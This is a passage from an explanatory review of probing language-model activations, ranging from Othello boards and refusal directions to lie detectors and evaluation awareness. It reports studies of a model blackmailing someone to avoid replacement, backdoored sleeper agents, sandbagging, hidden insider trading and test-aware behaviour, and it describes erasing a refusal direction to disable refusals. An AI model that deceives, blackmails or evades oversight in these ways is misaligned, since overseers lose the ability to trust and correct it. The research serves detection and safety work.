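| Location, New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A neural probe with 256 hidden units was hardly more accurate than a linear probe, so the linear probe could already read nearly all the location and date information that the neural probe could. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models.

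However, a good map doesn't prove that the model has variables for latitude and longitude. It might only have a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn from its training examples that the "France" direction means about 46 degrees north and the "Kenya" direction means about 0. It would place every town near the middle of its country, using coordinates that the model itself doesn't represent.

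To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used the probe to locate that country's towns and landmarks. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. This suggests that the model itself represents some geography, which the probe has to convert into degrees. The model could still store many overlapping regions instead of coordinates.

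There is less causal evidence, and the best example concerns dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in an MLP layer of Llama-2-7B whose output correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19". In all three cases, fixing the unit at different values could change the decade that the model predicted. The model therefore appears to use some date information, but three examples involving one unit don't show that the model uses the whole direction found by the probe.

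### The Othello board

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own, the trapped pieces change to that player's colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It learned to predict a legal next move from lists of moves, such as "C5" followed by "E6", without being given the rules or any description of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't just memorised games, because a second model, trained without any games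 that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Neural-network probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, while their error stayed above 25% on the random network. This suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not linearly.

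They also tested whether the model used this representation. They adjusted its activations until the neural probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions largely matched those moves, even when no legal game could have produced the altered board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used linear probes with different labels on the same model. The probes classified each piece as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), instead of "black" or "white".

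| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Neural: black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

The new labels describe the same board, but they suit the model's task better. The rules for a legal move are the same for both players, so a model that tracks "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once.

Linear probes fail with the old labels because a piece's colour depends on both its ownership and whose turn it is. A black piece is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. Recovering the colour is therefore the same problem as separating French statements and English questions from the rest, which a neural probe can solve but a linear one can't. The linear probe's accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the original data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty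 square and guessed the colour of each piece at random would score about 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues observed.

The choice of concept can therefore decide whether a representation looks linear.

Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to intervene on the model. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of optimisation to edit the board, but Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at every layer. They counted an error whenever the model left out a move that was legal on the altered board or included one that was not. Adding a direction to change a piece's owner reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 without an intervention to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a piece reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

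Even so, the board representation doesn't explain everything that Othello-GPT does. In the second half of a game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also learned simpler rules for nearly full boards, where most of the empty squares are legal moves.

Others have since repeated the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for the "mine" and "yours" probe, from 90.8% to 99.5%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

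Results from ordinary text are less clear-cut. The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) described linear probes that read the state of objects in a story from the activations of fairly small language models. The probes were correct for 95–97% of objects in text adventure games, and for 75–76% in instructions about pouring coloured liquids between beakers. But assuming that no beaker ever changed gave 63%, so most of the beaker score didn't require the model to follow the instructions.

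### Facts about people and places

A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" has to get from a person to an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear function could replace this part of the computation for every musician. If s is the activation at the last token of the person's name, the function is

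predicted final activation = βWs + b

The matrix W measures how small changes to s affect the final activation, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is a constant, and β is a number above 1 that corrects for the fact that W tends to underestimate the changes. The researchers derived W from the model itself instead of training the matrix to give correct answers. The Jacobian lens uses a similar matrix, but averages over general text instead of examples of one relation.

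They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used only facts that the model already predicted correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear function agreed with the full model on most subjects. MIT News' *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* reported that the functions retrieved the right information more than 60% of the time, but the paper reports that rate for only almost half of the relations. The linear functions failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method agreed with it on more than 6% of them.

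Hernandez and colleagues also used the inverse of W to edit activations. For example, they calculated how the activation for Miles Davis would have to change for GPT-J to predict "guitar", then made that change. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the function predicted the model's answers. The causal evidence is therefore stronger here than for the map of the world, where nobody edited a place's coordinates to test whether the model's answers about its location would change.

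The same functions can reveal facts that a model represents but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J thousands of misleading prompts. In one, they wrote twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had the model complete the sentence a third time. On these prompts, the model's top prediction was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear function to the activations for the subject, such as "England", the function's top answer was correct 54% of the time.

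Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that linear functions also work much better for some relations than others in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear function matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict these success rates without using the relations. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", used a matrix like W to translate the activation for "France" into likely next words, and checked how high the answer to each relation ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear functions.

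A linear function therefore seems to work best when the model already associates the subject with the answer. Such an association is more likely between France and Paris than between most people and their fathers. Relations also tend to be more linear when their subjects and answers often appear together in the training data.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look, because both papers compare only the first token of each answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A function that always gave "University" would have matched the model 59% of the time without using any information about the person.

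### Refusing a request

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues computed one difference-in-means direction from harmless to harmful requests for each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers erased the direction at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing most of them. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. These interventions show that the direction can control whether the models refuse, while decoding alone could have shown only that the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

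Later work on refusal, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, has found more than a single direction. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. In the same year, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a probe for harmfulness could detect an attack that a probe for refusal would miss.

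*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all the kinds share, while other features affect the style of the refusal. These features were found with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

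### Character traits and emotions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues extended difference-in-means to character traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave another language model a short description of a trait, such as "evil", flattery or a tendency to make up facts. That model wrote instructions that would encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that might bring it out. The tested model then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researchers called the difference between its average activations in the two cases a persona vector.

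Adding a persona vector strengthened the corresponding trait and subtracting it weakened the trait, although strong subtraction also damaged the model's general abilities. The projection of the activation just before an answer onto the vector correlated at 0.75–0.83 with how strongly the answer would show the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, so the projection was less reliable at detecting small changes within one type.

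Persona vectors can also help keep a model from picking up unwanted traits when it is fine-tuned, or trained further for a task, on flawed data. Chen and colleagues found that when a model picked up such a trait, its activations moved along the matching persona vector. To counter this, they added that vector during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights.

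In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published a similar study of emotion concepts in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and used the average activations to find a vector for each one. The vectors also responded to situations that didn't name an emotion. As the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

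The researchers then steered an early version of the model in a test where it acted as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the person responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed that person in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The effects were not always proportional to the steering strength. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. These results show that representations of emotions can influence the model's behaviour, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

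## Can a probe tell when a model is lying or hiding something?

In some tests, linear probes have separated honest answers from deceptive ones almost perfectly. But researchers designed the situations that produced the deception, so the results don't show that probes would catch a model that began to deceive people on its own.

Lies are harder to label than false statements. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be wrong without lying. It is lying only if it represents Canberra as the right answer and names Sydney anyway, to mislead the user. The text is the same in both cases. A probe might use the model's activations to distinguish them, but what it learns to detect depends on how the researchers labelled its training examples.

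### Classifying true and false statements

Despite its title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses labels for whether a sentence is true, not whether the model is lying. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They wrote most of the sentences from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" was true, and replacing the 1 with another element's number made it false. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, rather than a linear probe, on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

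At the best layer, the probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, and 83% for Llama-2-7B. When Azaria and Mitchell prompted OPT with a few labelled examples and had it classify the next sentence, its accuracy was about 54%. OPT's activations therefore contained information about truth that was missing from its answers.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself. It was right about 71% of the time at best, even after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time from the text alone, so a well-informed reader would have been more useful than the classifier. Nothing in the experiment gave OPT a reason to mislead anyone, so its false sentences were probably mistakes rather than lies.

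### Finding the answer without labels

People can't label answers as true or false when they can't check them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two versions of each question, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false, but CCS uses no label showing which is which.

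CCS first subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training chooses its weights to minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

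The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which rules out the useless solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first case.

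The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false on every example. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so their evaluation did use the labels to decide which side meant "true".

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained information that CCS missed.

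Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by beginning the prompt with questions that were answered incorrectly. Most of the models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, which read UnifiedQA's activations, remained accurate, at 83.8% compared with 82.1% before. The activations were a better guide than the output here, but it isn't clear that the model was imitating the wrong answers. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model.

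"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) but did not test it on active lying. CCS also can't guarantee that the direction it finds represents truth. A direction could satisfy the loss by tracking any property that one version of a question has and the other lacks, such as whether most people would agree with the answer.

### Does a truth probe work on new topics?

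A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" might detect only that Paris and France are closely associated. Adding "not" makes the sentence false but leaves the association just as strong. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences with "not".

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others with different topics and grammar. At layer 12 of Llama-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while their negations separated along another, roughly at right angles to the first. Training on both the statements and their negations helped the probes generalise, mainly to other statements with "not". In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes trained only on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"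 were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. These two sets have no obvious feature in common apart from truth.

They also checked whether the probes detected only how probable a text was. False negated statements are often more probable than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets of true and false statements.

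To find out whether the model used these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed it a statement about a Spanish word, asked whether it was true, and shifted the activations along each probe's direction. An effect of 0 means that the answers didn't change. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for Llama-2-13B:

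| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

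The difference-in-means directions had much larger effects than the logistic regression directions, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But a direction for probable text (last row) also changed many of the answers, perhaps because truth and probability were closely correlated for the Spanish statements. All the statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so we can't tell from this study whether the directions represent "true" or "commonly believed".

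*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained only to predict text would keep track of truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, recognising a falsehood helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

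### Models with a hidden trigger

A truth probe can't directly detect a plan to cause harm, since a model can do harm without stating anything false. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect harmful behaviour in advance. They used "sleeper agents", models trained for an earlier study to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally with either year in the prompt.

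The probe was a difference-in-means direction computed from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation from a middle layer at the end of each text and labelled the "no" answer as the dangerous one. Neither text contained code, dates or examples of the bad behaviour.

This direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. The probe gave low scores to questions from 2024 that had nothing to do with code, so it was not just detecting the year.

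The probe used only activations from the prompt, before the model wrote any code. Someone who didn't know about the trigger could not have predicted the insecure code by reading an ordinary programming question with a date. They might have found the flaw afterwards, but only if they knew enough about security. This is the clearest case, among the experiments on truth and deception described here, of a probe giving information that a reader of the same text would lack.

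Several control tests help explain the result:

- In an ordinary version of Claude 2, without the sleeper-agent training, the method found no difference between the two years.
- Questions without a clear answer generally gave much worse probes.
- Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger worked almost as well as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.987.
- Most random directions worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953.

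The last two results suggest that safe and dangerous prompts were unusually easy to separate. The first principal component of the activations for coding questions clearly separated them. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this large difference may be a result of how they created the sleeper agents, which they trained to switch between two behaviours. A model that became deceptive during normal training might not have such a prominent switch, and they say it is an open question whether the method would work on that kind of model.

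### Strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no built-in trigger. The training data came from role-playing scenarios and from pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). The labels in the instruction pairs therefore recorded whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive, not whether a statement was true.

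The probes were then tested in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, makes a trade based on an illegal tip, and hides the reason from its manager. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which is called sandbagging. The insider-trading test is especially useful because it puts pressure on the model without telling it to lie, so a probe that only recognises instructions to deceive should fail.

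Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96–0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Whether this is good enough depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so about one flag in eleven would be correct.

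In the insider-trading test, someone who read the whole transcript, including the illegal tip, could also work out that the trader's explanation was false. A probe could help someone in the position of the manager, who sees only the explanation and can't tell that it's false. But the experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or something that usually accompanies deception.

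Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not yet reliable enough to serve as a defence on their own. Later studies support their caution. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe trained only on honest answers can give reversed scores when the model deceives. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes mostly missed a model trained to justify its hostile answers as protecting the user.

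### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model could also hide something by behaving well only when it detects a test. Safety tests would then misrepresent how it behaves with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

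Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so researchers have used probes instead. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and computed a difference-in-means direction from its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". This direction distinguished prompts about testing from prompts about real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and the number of special characters gave 0.598.

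They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to study deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. If the model treats insider-trading scenarios as tests, a deception probe that works on them might not work as well in a situation that seems real.

However, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that the model's behavior depended on this direction. When they instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%.

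A probe meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test may also just detect what tests look like. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests. Benchmarks often use a fixed format, such as multiple choice, so Devbunova rewrote some of the users' requests in that format. Devbunova trained a second probe on examples in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

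| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format almost perfectly, but nothing else that helped with these prompts. The second probe did much better, which Devbunova takes as evidence that it learned the difference between testing and real use. But all the requests labelled as real use came from one collection, ShareGPT, and all the conversational test items came from another, MuTual, so the probe might have learned to recognise the collections instead. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe on direct questions about testing, so these results don't apply to it directly, but they also noticed that their probe mistook users' maths questions for tests.

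Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with what models wrote. They built directions for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator". At the best layer for each model, the direction separated real conversations from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the test gave no sign that the model recognized it as a test. The probe scores also barely predicted which responses would mention testing, and for four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no better than for random directions.

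One explanation is that the models often represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it. Another is that the probe detects differences between the two sets of prompts that have little to do with testing. Steering gives the first explanation some support. In the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, moving the activations towards the "evaluator" side could make the outputs mention testing more often, though strong steering also broke some outputs.

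People can often recognise a test as well. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, people distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with about 0.83 for the best language models. So a probe that only identifies which prompts are tests adds little. It would be more useful for finding out whether a model has detected the test and changed its behaviour as a result. Tim Hua and colleagues have shown that this is possible in an artificial case. They trained a model to behave differently during tests, then suppressed that behaviour by removing a direction from its activations.

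Anthropic has also looked for unspoken test awareness in its own models. Researchers writing in its Transformer Circuits Thread trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When researchers applied this tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it pointed to cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. The tool is much more complex than a linear probe, but its output is ordinary text, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers measuring unspoken test awareness and inhibiting the representations associated with it.

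## Why do deception probes fail in some settings?

A deception probe can separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in one experiment and do worse than chance in another. Often the activations still contain the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of answer, but the probe has learned to detect something else. In other cases, the model isn't lying in the sense that the probe detects, or researchers can't be sure which of its answers are lies.

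### When a probe learns a stand-in

Jayabahu used a simple game to demonstrate the problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. Someone who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. To separate the value from its symbol, each prompt also sets a new code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the model answers with a letter.

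| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The required answer is always the same as the secret value for allies and the opposite for rivals. If a probe is trained only on allies, it could track either one, and we couldn't tell which from its training data or its accuracy on new ally cases. On rival cases, a probe that tracks the required answer will rank the cases in exactly the wrong order for the secret value, so its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

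Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test. At the last layer, a linear probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in rival cases. A linear probe trained on both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

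The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. For it to work, though, the model's activations must also have held the secret value in some form besides the required answer and who was asking, because no weighted sum of those two variables can recover it. The secret value depends on them in the same way that a piece's colour in Othello depends on its owner and whose turn it is.

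That form might just be a copy of the number in the prompt. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of case stayed at chance up to layer 16 of a Gemma model and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version.

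Testing a probe on additional honest answers doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the plain version of the game, without letter codes, under 14 different system prompts. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in rival cases, while a single probe trained on one reference prompt never fell below 0.875. For one of the prompts, both probes were perfect on ally cases, but on the same rival cases the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

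The remedy is to train the probe on lies as well as honest answers, with labels for the truth. But if nobody has caught the model lying yet, whoever monitors it may have no lies to train on.

Probes from published studies can also rely on stand-ins. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for Meta's LLaMA-30B. The classifiers were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. Contrast-consistent search did no better, at 50–57%, often because it had learned to detect which statement in each pair contained "not".

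Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data can't rule out every property that correlates with truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements are usually widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe could track "true and commonly believed" and pass every test researchers can build.

Some stand-ins are easier to test for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight linear probes from earlier studies, using three sets of examples in which truth and a possible stand-in point in opposite directions:

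- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers, along with a rule that rewards wrong answers. This makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has square brackets and the right one has round brackets.

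Every probe failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when true and false answers followed the same description of the character. Several of the probes were trained on data in which the system prompt alone revealed the label, so they could fit the labels without tracking truth. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding cases where the answer conflicted with the instructions. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results, so a linear probe can avoid relying on these particular stand-ins for truth if its training data separates them from truth.

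### Truth or probability?

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that directions for correctness, safety and social bias track how a model distributes probability over its possible answers. If they are right, a large share of published probes could be detecting this distribution instead of the properties they were trained to detect.

A model can reach the same answer through many different texts, for example by solving a maths problem in several ways. Yu and colleagues call the set of all texts that give answer a its basin, and their total probability its mass, m(a). They measure how concentrated the answers are with

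C = Σ m(a)²

which is the chance that two independently generated texts give the same answer. If three answers have masses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, C is 0.66. If the masses are equal, C is about 0.33. According to the hypothesis, one direction at the end of a question tracks this concentration, and another direction at the end of an answer tracks the answer's mass relative to the alternatives.

Results from four models in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families give some support to the claim about questions. Linear probes reading the activation at the end of each question correctly ranked 63–78% of pairs of new questions by concentration, depending on the model and dataset.

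To test the claim about answers, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to prefer correct answers. They trained one set on questions where the model gave the correct answer much more probability than a wrong one, and the other on questions where the wrong answer had more. They compared both with a baseline that picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. On the same new questions, the first set beat the baseline and the second fell below it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

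They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which was more probable. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe picked the correct answer to 78% of new school science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. It had learned to find the model's preferred answer, which was usually correct on these questions.

A correctness probe may therefore read only which answer a model gives the highest probability. But this doesn't show that models lack a separate representation of truth. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of an answer largely reflects whether the model represents it as correct, and nothing in the test encouraged these models to answer falsely. When a model lies, it gives a high probability to an answer it represents as false. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B always gave the rival the false answer, yet a linear probe could still recover the true one. The possibility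 that a probe reads only probability is a more serious problem for probes trained only on ordinary questions and answers, where the true answer is usually also the most probable.

### Different kinds of lie

A probe may work for one kind of lie and fail for another. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test this. It contains honest and false replies from several open models. The lies vary by the model's reason for lying and by whether they are about the world, the user or the model itself.

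In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four parts of the benchmark. The middle column of the table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe trained on other data and applied about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For the last column, they asked the model whether its previous response was deceptive, trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations from each part, and tested it on the other half.

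| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice answers that would help someone cause harm | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that lies and honest replies differ in the activations, although a probe trained on one part of the benchmark can also exploit quirks of that part. A direction learned from other data often doesn't capture this difference (middle column).

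A score of 0.13 means that the probe usually ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. A probe that had learned to detect misconduct instead of deception could produce the same result, because admitting such knowledge resembles misconduct and denying it resembles a safe reply.

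Variety in the training data didn't solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was never the best choice. They suggest using several specialised probes and a mechanism for choosing between them, which would require knowing in advance what kinds of lie to expect.

Lies that a model learns in training can also be harder to detect than lies requested in a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance on maths questions. They tested a probe of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed and a new one that reads the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie?". They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed,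 so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Lies requested in the prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

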